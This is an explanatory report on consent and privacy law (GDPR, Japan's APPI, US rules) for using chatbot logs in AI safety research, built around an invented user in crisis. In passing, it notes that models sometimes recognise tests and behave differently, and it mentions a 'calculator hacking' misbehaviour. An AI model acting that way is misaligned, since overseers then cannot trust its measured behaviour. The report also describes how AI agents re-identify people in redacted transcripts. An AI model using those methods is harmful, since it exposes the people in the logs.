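# Consent and legal limits on using chat logs for AI safety research

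## What chat logs contain and why safety researchers want them

A chat log is the stored record of a user's conversation with an AI system, along with account data and timestamps. Providers, the companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold these logs. Researchers who study how AI systems cause or prevent harm want the logs because they show what people actually ask and how the system answers. The logs also contain confessions, diagnoses and family matters that users may have told nobody else. Privacy law in Europe, Japan and the United States therefore limits who may study them and for what purpose, and sometimes requires the user's consent first.

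### What a provider stores

A chat record contains more than the words of the conversation. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (June 2026 version), the company collects prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and data from any service the user has connected. It also holds the user's contact details, date of birth, payment history and name, which she has usually given at sign-up even if she never mentions it in a chat. The browser or device sends the date and time of each request and an IP address, from which OpenAI works out a rough location.

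Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the data Google collects, including chat summaries, the model's intermediate "thinking steps", and home or work addresses from the user's Google account. On a phone, Google may also collect contacts, call logs, and message logs.

The provider's own software generates some of the stored data. When a memory feature is on, the system carries details from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In its own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain errors about very sensitive matters.

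Providers also run classifiers, programs that score conversations for likely breaches of the rules. Anthropic keeps those scores for up to seven years, longer than the flagged text, according to its help page *How long do you store my data?*. Under its *Privacy Policy*, the company may also store another copy of a whole conversation when a user gives a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### Four uses of the same log

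Abuse monitoring means checking individual conversations for rule violations in order to act on the account, so the conversations must be traceable to accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a typical case. Following a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI investigated a network of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run romance and investment scams. The conversations also covered workers' debts, apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed indicators to industry partners and authorities.

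Safety researchers study conversations to learn how a system causes or prevents harm, and the user's identity is usually irrelevant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) measured how the company's model answered people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that a model update had cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It could reach this finding about its model without taking action against any user.

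Product improvement covers changes that make the service faster, cheaper or more useful. Google gives the examples of learning which of its models should handle a particular question and producing statistics on how people use the app.

Model training uses conversations to adjust the model itself. A policy change that took effect on October 8, 2025 allowed Anthropic to train on consumer chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes this training as something users "choose to allow", but the policy itself permits it unless the user opts out. Whether such a setting amounts to consent is a separate legal question.

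In practice the four uses overlap. OpenAI's policy lists preventing misuse separately, but puts research, product development and model training under one purpose. Anthropic can still use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models after a user opts out of training, including to "advance AI safety research", though the user may reasonably believe that opting out also keeps researchers away from her chats. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, compared the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy and found this exception in both. Turning off Google's "Keep Activity" setting stops the company from using future chats to improve its AI models, unless the user submits feedback, but human reviewers may still read chats to protect Google, its users and the public.

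Providers can separate research from monitoring by technical means. Anthropic does this with Clio, its tool for finding patterns across conversations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the research version doesn't give staff raw chats, whereas results from the safety version can be traced back to accounts.

### Why invented conversations are not enough

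Researchers routinely avoid the privacy problem by writing their own test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes the weaknesses of such tests. They cover too few situations and favour difficult or hostile prompts, and models sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently.

In another method, the team took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details automatically, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders then counted the misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material,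 the team could compare the method with an older test built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The new method was right 92% of the time, and the older test was right 54% of the time.

Forecasts based on real logs were not always reliable. For one misbehaviour, which the team calls "calculator hacking", the predicted rate was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. The method also worked on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, though less well. Private logs therefore improve this kind of research but are not the only way to do it, which matters where the law requires a use of personal data to be necessary.

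Research on people in crisis is difficult because their conversations are rare, and researchers cannot use invented prompts to estimate how rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking.

Because these conversations are rare, a search for them also flags many others. In a million messages, 500 contain the signs. If a detector caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would find 495 messages that contain the signs and 9,995 that don't, so about 95% of its hits would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this effect and accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases. A study of people in crisis therefore begins with software scanning the messages of people who are not in crisis and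 flagging many of those messages for closer inspection.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, argues that psychological harm can emerge over repeated interactions and depends heavily on the user's circumstances. An affectionate reply may be harmless on its own but damaging as part of a pattern. Misuse can also be hard to see in a single chat. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports a spam network in which no individual conversation broke the rules. To find such patterns, a provider has to link conversations, and a linked history reveals far more about a person than a single exchange.

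Akpinar and her colleagues propose a less intrusive method. Their detectors check only the AI's replies for eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. This reduces the need for people to label what users wrote, although the replies may still repeat personal information that the user has just disclosed. The method measures only risk, because whether anyone came to harm depends on facts about the user that the monitoring system does not have.

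Researchers can obtain consent even when studying mental-health conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a safety study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, used de-identified conversations from people who had opted into sharing data for research. Relying on volunteers can bias the sample, because they may differ from people who do not opt in, and someone in acute distress is poorly placed to make that choice.

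### The running example

This report tests the rules against one invented conversation. A woman with an ordinary consumer chatbot account has switched model training off. She tells the chatbot that she has stopped taking her medication, mentions her sister's name and diagnosis, and makes a remark that hints at self-harm. She does not rate or report the chatbot's reply, and she leaves the conversation in her history.

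Six weeks later, the provider's safety team is preparing a study of how the model answers people in crisis and wants to include this conversation. The team does not intend to contact her or restrict her account. Nobody has asked her about the study, or her sister, who may not know that a company has a record of her diagnosis.

Company practices differ. Williams and colleagues would have excluded the conversation because their study included only users who allowed their data to be used to improve models. Under Anthropic's policy, its use would depend on whether it had been flagged for safety review, and a hint might or might not trigger a flag. The law may be stricter than these providers' own rules, and its requirements depend on whether she lives in Lyon, Osaka or Ohio.

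### Three legal systems

In Lyon, personal data is covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general law on information about identified or identifiable people. The GDPR requires a legal ground for every use of this data. Consent is one of six grounds. Another is legitimate interest, which allows use without consent if the use is necessary for that interest and the person's own interests do not outweigh it. A provider can rely on different grounds for different uses of the same text. For example, OpenAI relies on its contract with the user to answer a prompt, and on legitimate interest to conduct research. The GDPR also bars using data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one, a rule called purpose limitation, and sets stricter conditions for health data.

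Osaka falls under Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in Japan. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), a company generally needs no consent to collect and use personal information if it specifies its purpose and notifies the person. With some exceptions, it needs consent to acquire sensitive data, change the stated purpose, give personal data to a third party or send it abroad. Japan amended the act in July 2026 to widen those exceptions, including for sharing data to produce statistics or train AI. The main changes take effect by July 2028, on a date the government has yet to set.

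The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so privacy protection in Ohio depends on several narrower sets of rules. A company's own privacy promises come first, because the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, can treat breaking them as a deceptive practice. Sector laws protect certain kinds of data when certain organizations hold them. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, but ordinarily not a company that offers a chatbot directly to consumers. State laws fill some of the gaps, unevenly. Anthropic has a separate health-data policy for Washington and states with similar laws, but it covers users who connect health apps to Claude, not those who only mention medication in an ordinary chat.

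### Who decides about the data

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. The provider is the controller for a consumer account like the one in the running example. At OpenAI, the responsible company is OpenAI Ireland Limited if the woman lives in Lyon, and OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco, if she lives in Osaka or Ohio.

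If she had used a work account, her employer would normally be the controller and the provider its processor. The employer might also be able to read the conversation, since administrators of ChatGPT business accounts can access their users' content. A developer interface, or API, lets another company build its own app on the provider's model. That company then usually decides what happens to the data, and the user may not know whose model is answering. Providers' contracts with business customers govern these logs, rather than their consumer privacy policies. If a processor used such logs for its own study, it would be deciding on a new purpose, and the GDPR would treat it as a controller for that use.

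Some recent deployments of advanced models have required business customers to let the provider retain sensitive content for safety monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing an alternative in which automated checks send it a narrow safety signal without exposing the prompts, while Anthropic requires data logs.

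## When a conversation counts as personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data. If the safety team could make the woman's conversation anonymous, it could study the text without a legal ground, without telling her and for as long as it liked. Providers therefore have good reason to strip identifying details from chat logs. But people also identify themselves through the stories they tell, and removing those would remove what the researchers want to read.

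### Identified, identifiable, pseudonymised, anonymous

A person is identified, even if nobody knows her name, when someone can tell her apart from everyone else in a given setting and could treat her differently as a result. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, the combination identifies the only person who does both.

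A person is identifiable if someone could pick them out by means "reasonably likely to be used", even if nobody has done so yet. Such means include searching the web and hiring an expert. The test excludes methods that are impossible in practice or would take disproportionate time, money and work, and it usually excludes illegal methods.

Pseudonymised data can no longer be linked to a specific person without extra information, which the controller keeps separately and protects. A provider pseudonymises a chat log by replacing the account number with a random code and storing the list that links codes to accounts separately and securely. Data are anonymous when the likelihood of identifying anyone is insignificant, even if it is not zero.

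### Redacting the running example

Suppose that the woman in Lyon wrote the following message, which adds a job and an invented small town to the example:

> "I stopped taking my lithium three weeks ago. My sister Claire is bipolar too and she'd be furious. I'm the only vet in Valbrune, so I can't just take time off. Some days I think everyone would manage fine without me."

The table removes one kind of detail at a time. Each row keeps the earlier deletions.

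| Detail removed | What remains | Who could still recognise her |
|---|---|---|
| Account name, email, IP address, account number | The whole message | Anyone who knows Valbrune's vet |
| "Claire" | Valbrune's only vet, on lithium, with a bipolar sister | The same people, and those who know the family can name the sister |
| "Valbrune" | The only vet in some town, on lithium, with a bipolar sister | Family, friends, perhaps some clients |
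| "vet" | Someone on lithium with a bipolar sister, who can't take time off | Her sister, her doctor, perhaps a close friend |
| "lithium" and "bipolar" | Someone who stopped a drug and has an ill sister | The provider, by matching the text to the original log |

The provider could identify her at every stage, because the original conversation is still in her history. The last deletion also ruins the study. Stopping lithium suddenly can bring on a relapse, so researchers need to know which drug she stopped to judge whether the chatbot's answer was safe.

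*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes this problem in real dialogues. Participants had agreed that the researchers could share their conversations after anonymising them. The researchers could easily replace an address with a placeholder, but they could not find a reliable way to mask a passage in which someone described a promotion in 2018 and a popular online course started during the pandemic.

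### How well software redacts

Providers cannot redact a million conversations by hand, so they rely on software. OpenAI has offered a free redaction model called Privacy Filter since April 2026. It detects names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and passwords or similar secrets, but has no category for jobs, illnesses, medicines or family ties. Even if it worked perfectly, it would redact the message above only as far as the third row of the table.

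The model misses some identifying text. OpenAI (2026) reports that its recall, the share of identifying text it finds, was 98% on the main benchmark, a large set of synthetic texts. Recall was 79.5% on synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, partly because that dataset contains unusual kinds of account number. Further training on a tenth of that dataset raised recall to 96%.

The model also found more of the identifying text when a phrase such as "my home number is" came before the detail (86%) than when there was no such clue (58%). Recall was lowest for addresses, at 41% even with a clue. In a similar test by language, recall was 96% in English and 76% in Japanese, so the same tool would give less protection to people who write in Japanese.

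OpenAI states that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and, in its own work, uses a version with extra training. OpenAI also recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text. In a study of people in crisis, such a review would require someone to read the conversations, even though its purpose is to keep people from reading them.

Other tools vary widely. In the benchmark *REDACT* (2026), Presidio, a widely used open-source redaction program, found only 7% of the most sensitive details. The general-purpose language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%. Newer models may do better, but redaction is difficult partly because people disagree about what should be removed. For *RedactionBench* (2026), Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues asked 85 people to redact documents. Participants matched the benchmark's labels for 89.4% of the details that are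 sensitive in any setting, such as passwords, but for only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. Chats probably contain more of these context-dependent details than the documents in the benchmark do.

Benchmark scores for tools that detect personal data need some caution. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) relabelled a dataset from the publisher of OpenAI's main benchmark. For five types of number, including passport and credit card numbers, they rejected between 59% and 86% of the original labels, mostly because nothing in the text showed what the number was. They used 100,000 real chatbot conversations to limit false alarms in their own detector, which was built at Cisco and covers twelve kinds of structured identifier. But they measured its recall on benchmarks, so the study does not show how much a tool misses in real chats.

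### What AI can recover from redacted text

A person can still be identifiable from a chat log after a redaction tool has removed everything it was set to find. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which users described themselves and asked a language model to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information about country and gender.

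The model also made systematic mistakes. It misclassified half of the women as men and placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Knowing a user's country and gender is not enough to identify them, but it shrinks the group within which their job or illness must be unique to do so.

Several teams have tried to identify the people in redacted transcripts, usually using a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published after removing identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that an AI agent with web search linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. Scientists are easy to identify because their work is online. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

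Nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities, so Wen and Li also generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The best AI agents named the right person in about 48% of them. The researchers then masked names, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that agents had already solved, and at least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them. These figures overstate the risk to most chatbot users, because the people behind the interviews had all published information about themselves online. They may be more accurate for someone like a vet with a clinic website.

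There is little evidence on how easily people can be identified from actual chat logs. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths in a collection of ChatGPT logs and gave an agent 30 conversations that touched on private matters. It correctly named one user. The logs came from at most twelve people, all known to the researchers, which made the result easy to check and the task easier than it would be for someone who didn't know them. A provider's employee or contractor who recognises a neighbour would have the same advantage.

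### One log, two holders

Whether the woman is identifiable may depend on who has the text. The leading ruling is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (EDPS v SRB), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each under a random code that only the SRB could link to a person. Some commenters complained that the SRB's privacy statement did not mention Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

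The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the people who wrote them in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Deloitte met those conditions.

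The Court, however, judged the duty to inform from the SRB's perspective at the time of collection, because people need to know which recipients will get their data when they decide whether to provide it. The SRB should therefore have told them about Deloitte when it collected their data, even if Deloitte could never have identified any author.

The case arose under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets the shared definitions the same way under the GDPR. A proposed EU redefinition of personal data would make the GDPR state explicitly that whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

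### Stripped logs in a contractor's hands

Suppose the provider replaces the account data in the woman's conversation with a random code and sends the conversation to a contractor, who follows the provider's instructions in grading the chatbot's replies. The contractor cannot look up accounts. On a quick reading of EDPS v SRB, the contractor might hold no personal data.

The EDPB rejects that conclusion in its guidelines. It says that when a company handles data for a controller, the controller's ability to identify people counts for both. On this view, the contractor is processing personal data and has a processor's legal duties, because the provider can identify the woman. The Board infers this from the purpose of the rules on processors, which is to stop companies escaping the GDPR by outsourcing. A contractor could contest the inference. The Supervisor had argued in court that Deloitte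 was not a controller and was bound by contract to the SRB, but the Court still considered what Deloitte itself could find out.

For an independent university team that chooses its own questions and methods, the legal test is whether the team itself could identify the person. If the message still mentions Valbrune's only vet, a web search is enough to identify the vet, so the team holds personal data. If the provider has removed the town and the job, the team may hold anonymous data, even though the provider still holds personal data.

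In both cases the provider needs a legal ground for the transfer. It should also have told the woman about this kind of recipient when she typed the message, rather than six weeks later, when the safety team plans its study.

### The EDPB's draft test for anonymity

On 7 July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation, which update an opinion from 2014. The draft was open for public comment until 30 October, according to Chatzitheodorou in *It's all 'relative'*, so the final text may differ.

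The draft sets out three criteria. A dataset that meets all of them is safely anonymous:

- **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person. The more a record holds, the likelier it is to be unique, and a long chat history almost always will be.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record with information about the same person held elsewhere, such as the vet's entry in a professional register.
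- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect her and that general knowledge would not reveal. "Many people who stop lithium do so without telling their family" passes this test. "The vet in Valbrune has stopped her lithium" does not.

Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the controller then has to examine whether the failure really lets someone single out a person. The controller can do this separately for each likely holder of the data or, more cautiously, ignore the differences between holders.

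The EDPB tells controllers to consider whether people other than the intended recipient could re-identify someone from the data. Depending on the case, these may include rogue employees, relatives, journalists, police and criminals. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical safeguards but cannot replace them. Because AI agents are making re-identification cheaper, the EDPB's draft recommends repeating the assessment as the tools improve.

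One provision is especially hard for large sets of conversations to meet, because the whole set counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. By that standard, 43 verified matches among 1,250 published interviews seem like too many, even though 96.6% of the interviews went unmatched.

Removing the user's identity does not anonymise other people in the text. In a letter about plans to make Google share search data with competitors, Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, pointed out that the required anonymisation covered only the person searching. The GDPR would still protect anyone mentioned in the queries. Similarly, if a woman tells a chatbot that her sister Claire has bipolar disorder, a log that hides the woman's identity but identifies Claire is still personal data.

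Anonymising a log is itself a use of personal data, so the safety team needs a legal ground, plus one of the GDPR's exceptions for health data, before it starts. Anonymising promptly and deleting the original strengthens a provider's case for relying on legitimate interest. The draft warns controllers not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people remain identifiable. Providers can also publish only group-level results, by clustering conversations or adding statistical noise, and the same three criteria apply to those results.

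### Japan's two categories

The APPI has a category between personal and anonymous data that the GDPR lacks, and it makes in-house research considerably easier.

Pseudonymously processed information cannot identify a specific person unless someone combines it with other information. A company creates it by removing names and other identifying descriptions, official identification codes such as passport numbers, and details that could cause financial loss, such as credit card numbers. The company may then use the result internally for a new purpose without the person's consent, even if that purpose is unrelated to the original one, as long as it publishes the new purpose. It must protect the deleted details and may not try to identify anyone or use contact details in the data to reach them. It may not pass the data to third parties unless a law requires it, but it may give the data to a contractor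 or share it with named partners under the act's rules on joint use.

Anonymously processed information has to meet a higher standard, under which nobody should be able to identify the person or restore the original data. Japan's data-protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), judges this by what an ordinary person or business could do, and does not demand protection against every conceivable technique. The company must also remove the codes that link the data to its other records, and remove or generalise unusual details, such as a very rare illness or an age of 116. It can then use the data for any purpose and give them to others without consent. It must publish the types of information the data contain. Before sharing the data, it must also publish how it will share them and tell the recipient that they are anonymously processed information. Neither the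 company nor the recipient may try to re-identify anyone.

The safety team in Osaka could therefore pseudonymise the woman's conversation, publish its research purpose and study the chatbot's answers without removing the drug or the diagnosis from the text. The ban on re-identification would stop the team from using that copy to find out who she is, even if her remark about self-harm worried them. To give the conversation to an outside university for the university's own research, the provider would have to meet the requirements of the stricter category, and a small-town vet with a bipolar sister might be too distinctive for that.

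### "De-identified" in the United States

American laws mostly use the term "de-identified" data. Rijo (2026) observes in *Explaining de-identification* that the purpose of de-identification is more legal than technical, since it exempts data from regulation. How much information a company has to remove depends on the statute.

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, data are de-identified only if nobody could reasonably use them to infer information about a particular consumer or link them to that person. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep them that way, promise publicly not to re-identify them, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. Contracts are therefore part of California's definition, whereas the EDPB treats them as a supplement.

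HIPAA offers two routes to de-identification. Under "expert determination", a qualified specialist documents that the risk of identification is very small. Under "safe harbor", the organisation deletes 18 types of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, dates more precise than a year, email addresses and IP addresses. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the person. The rule also covers identifiers of relatives, employers and household members, so "Claire" and "Valbrune" would both have to go. "Lithium" and "bipolar" could stay, and so could "vet" unless the job was distinctive enough to identify her. A hospital could call the result de-identified, even though it roughly matches the third row of the table, where friends and family would still recognise her.

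Neither law protects the woman in Ohio, because California's covers only that state's residents and HIPAA does not ordinarily apply to her provider, so she has to rely on the provider's own promises. Since 2012, the Federal Trade Commission has recommended a test much like California's: reasonable de-identification, a public commitment and contracts with recipients. If the provider tells users that it studies only de-identified conversations and then gives researchers one that any of her neighbours would recognise as hers, the Commission could treat the promise as deceptive.

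## What counts as consent

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal ground to study the woman's conversation as long as it is personal data, and the most obvious ground is her consent. She accepted the provider's terms when she opened her account and later switched model training off, but neither act concerned a safety study. Europe, Japan and the United States set very different standards for when a provider may treat such acts as consent.

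### The GDPR's conditions

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The person must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. The provider must be able to prove that they consented.

Consent is freely given if the user can refuse without suffering for it. A provider therefore can't normally make people agree to research as a condition of using its chatbot if the chatbot can work without that research. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft that the Board adopted in April for public consultation, also advise against relying on consent when a power imbalance puts it in doubt, as may happen with prisoners or school pupils. The same applies when an illness severely affects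 someone's capacity to decide, although being a patient does not in itself rule out consent.

Consent is specific if it covers a stated purpose, and a provider with two unrelated purposes should let users accept one and refuse the other. For her consent to be informed, the woman needs to know at least who will use her data, which data they will use, what for, and that she can withdraw her consent. Consent is unambiguous only if she does something to express it, so silence and inactivity don't count. Because her message contains health data, her consent would also have to be explicit. She could give it by ticking an empty box next to a sentence that mentions health information.

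When a user withdraws consent, the provider's earlier use of her data remains lawful, but the provider must then stop and, unless it has another legal ground, delete or anonymise the data. A safety team could drop her conversation from a study in progress, but training is harder to reverse. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that after a user turns the setting off, her data stay in models the company has already trained and in training that has already started.

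### Four ways of asking

Most users have clicked to accept terms of service. The GDPR requires a request for consent to be distinguishable from other matters, but terms of service also cover matters such as payment and copyright. In *Orange Romania* (2020), a telephone company cited a clause in signed contracts as proof that customers had agreed to let it copy their identity documents. The Court of Justice held that the clause did not prove consent if the company's staff had ticked the relevant box before the customer signed. Clicking to accept a chatbot's terms is also weak as a form of consent because anyone who refuses can't get an account.

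A toggle that is already on does not count as consent, because the user has done nothing to agree. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court rejected a pre-ticked box for cookies, partly because nobody could tell whether a user who left the box ticked had read the text beside it.

An opt-out has the same defect if the provider presents it as consent. It can still protect users when the provider relies on a different legal ground, such as legitimate interest. The woman in Lyon opted out of training. Strictly speaking, she has not refused a study of the chatbot's answers, because such a study is not training. But a provider claiming her consent would have to show that she did something to give it, and her only choice about secondary uses of her chats was to refuse training.

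A well-designed pop-up can produce valid consent. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes a pop-up that presented new terms together with a choice about model training. After October 8, 2025, users had to make that choice to continue using Claude, but they could refuse training and still continue. However, Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reports that the setting was on by default, and Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. If a user accepted the terms without touching the toggle, the *Planet49* objection would apply. The setting also combined two purposes, better detection of harmful content and better skills such as coding, so users could not consent to the safety purpose alone.

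For the crisis study, a valid pop-up would name the study, mention health data and say whether people will read the chats. It would offer "yes" and "no" with equal prominence, and the chatbot would work the same way after either answer.

Deciding when to ask for consent is harder. The EDPB describes an institute that studies people with a neurological disease, takes advice from a patients' organisation, and excludes those too ill to consent freely. A safety team that did the same would exclude people in the most acute distress, whose conversations it most needs. Asking the woman six weeks later might solve that problem, but if the pop-up went only to people whose chats suggested a crisis, she would also learn that software had picked out hers. The provider could avoid this by asking all users in advance, before it knows exactly what it will study.

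### Broad and dynamic consent

The GDPR allows some flexibility when researchers can't yet fully specify how they will use the data. With broad consent, a person agrees to the use of her data in an area of research before anyone has planned the individual projects. With dynamic consent, researchers ask her again for each project, or each stage of one, as its purpose becomes known.

According to the EDPB, researchers who ask for broad consent still have to set limits on it. They can name a field, such as medical research on cancer, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments, but "scientific research" alone is too broad. Before each project, they have to check that it falls within those limits and within what participants would reasonably expect. If it doesn't, they should ask for consent again.

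Researchers also have to compensate for the vagueness of the original consent request. They should publish details of each project so that people can decide whether to withdraw, and offer updates, such as a newsletter. Other safeguards may include an expiry date, an independent trustee who controls access, or an oversight body with a participants' representative. In the EDPB's example, a network of university hospitals collects treatment data for research over five years, then asks returning patients for consent again. An ethics committee approves each project, although the patients' broad consent already covers it.

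By analogy, "research to improve safety" is probably too vague for a chatbot provider, because it could cover anything from studying suicide prevention to tuning a spam filter. "Research on how our chatbot responds to people in distress" would be easier to defend. The woman could understand it before she was in distress, and it would cover the planned study without describing its method. The rules on broad consent apply only to genuine scientific research, so a provider could not rely on them for ordinary product testing.

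Dynamic consent gives users more control and suits projects in which researchers stay in contact with participants. A provider can easily ask its users for consent through the app. But if it asked often, many people would learn to dismiss the pop-up without reading it, and their consent would be less informed.

### Lower thresholds in Japan and the United States

Japan's APPI requires consent in fewer situations than many users might expect, and it doesn't spell out the GDPR's conditions for consent. The PPC's guidelines describe consent as a person's expression of agreement, which a company must obtain in a way that is reasonable and appropriate for its business and its use of the data. A click on a button, a ticked box, an email or a spoken answer can be enough. The act gives people no general right to withdraw consent, but in certain circumstances they can demand that a company stop using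 their data.

When someone gives a company her own health information directly, the PPC treats this as consent to the company's acquiring it. The woman in Osaka therefore gave that consent when she typed hers into the chatbot. If the provider's published purposes include research on the chatbot's safety, it can study the conversation in-house without asking her for further consent.

In Ohio, a provider can usually rely on notice, which means publishing a policy that mentions research and treating a user's continued use of the service as acceptance. American courts generally enforce terms that a user clicked to accept after a clear notice, and are more sceptical of terms behind an inconspicuous link. California's privacy law defines consent much as the GDPR does and says that accepting general terms doesn't count, but for most uses it gives residents a right to opt out rather than requiring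 companies to ask first. Wiretap laws have their own consent rules.

Since a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the Federal Trade Commission has maintained that a business needs people's express agreement before it applies a materially different privacy policy to data it already holds. If the provider added research to its policy during the six weeks after the woman's conversation, her continued use of the chatbot would not be a safe basis for including that conversation.

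### Research ethics and the Facebook experiment

Researchers often use "consent" differently, to mean a person's agreement to take part in a study. This agreement protects the participant's dignity and integrity, and ethical codes may require it even when data-protection law does not. The EDPB advises researchers to distinguish it from consent under the GDPR. A signed participation form may not meet the GDPR's standard, particularly for health data. A provider that relies on legitimate interest can still ask users for permission as an extra safeguard. One form can request both kinds of consent if participants can tell the requests apart.

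In the United States, the main rule on research ethics is the Common Rule, a regulation that federal agencies share. It requires an independent ethics board to review many studies of people, and researchers usually need the participants' informed consent. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. The rule mainly covers research that the federal government conducts or funds, so a company that pays for a study of its own users generally needs no ethics board. One exception is Maryland, which extends the Common Rule to all research on people in the state.

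For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. Software counted the emotional words in the users' own posts, and those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 and argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data-use policy. The journalist Kashmir Hill then reported in *Forbes* that the policy had not mentioned research until four months after the experiment.

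Cornell University's ethics board had decided it did not need to review the study because Hancock, who worked at Cornell, had seen only the results and no individual users' data. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. The journal's editor accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but noted that the experiment might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Facebook introduced an internal review process for research later that year.

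Facebook changed what people saw to influence their mood, while the safety team in the proposed crisis study would only examine a conversation that had already taken place. The team would be closer to what Facebook did if it gave distressed users two versions of the chatbot to see which helped more. On the other hand, the researchers at Facebook never read any posts, and a safety team might read the woman's message in full.

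### What users say they would accept

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US adults who used ChatGPT. Eighty-two percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less so than text messages and phone calls. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, and about 27% had used it for mental-health support.

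The team then tested which circumstances made sharing acceptable. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation. The researchers randomly varied seven factors: the recipient, its location, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had been told or asked, whether the data were anonymised, and whether identifying details had been removed. Participants rated each use from 0 to 100 on how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them.

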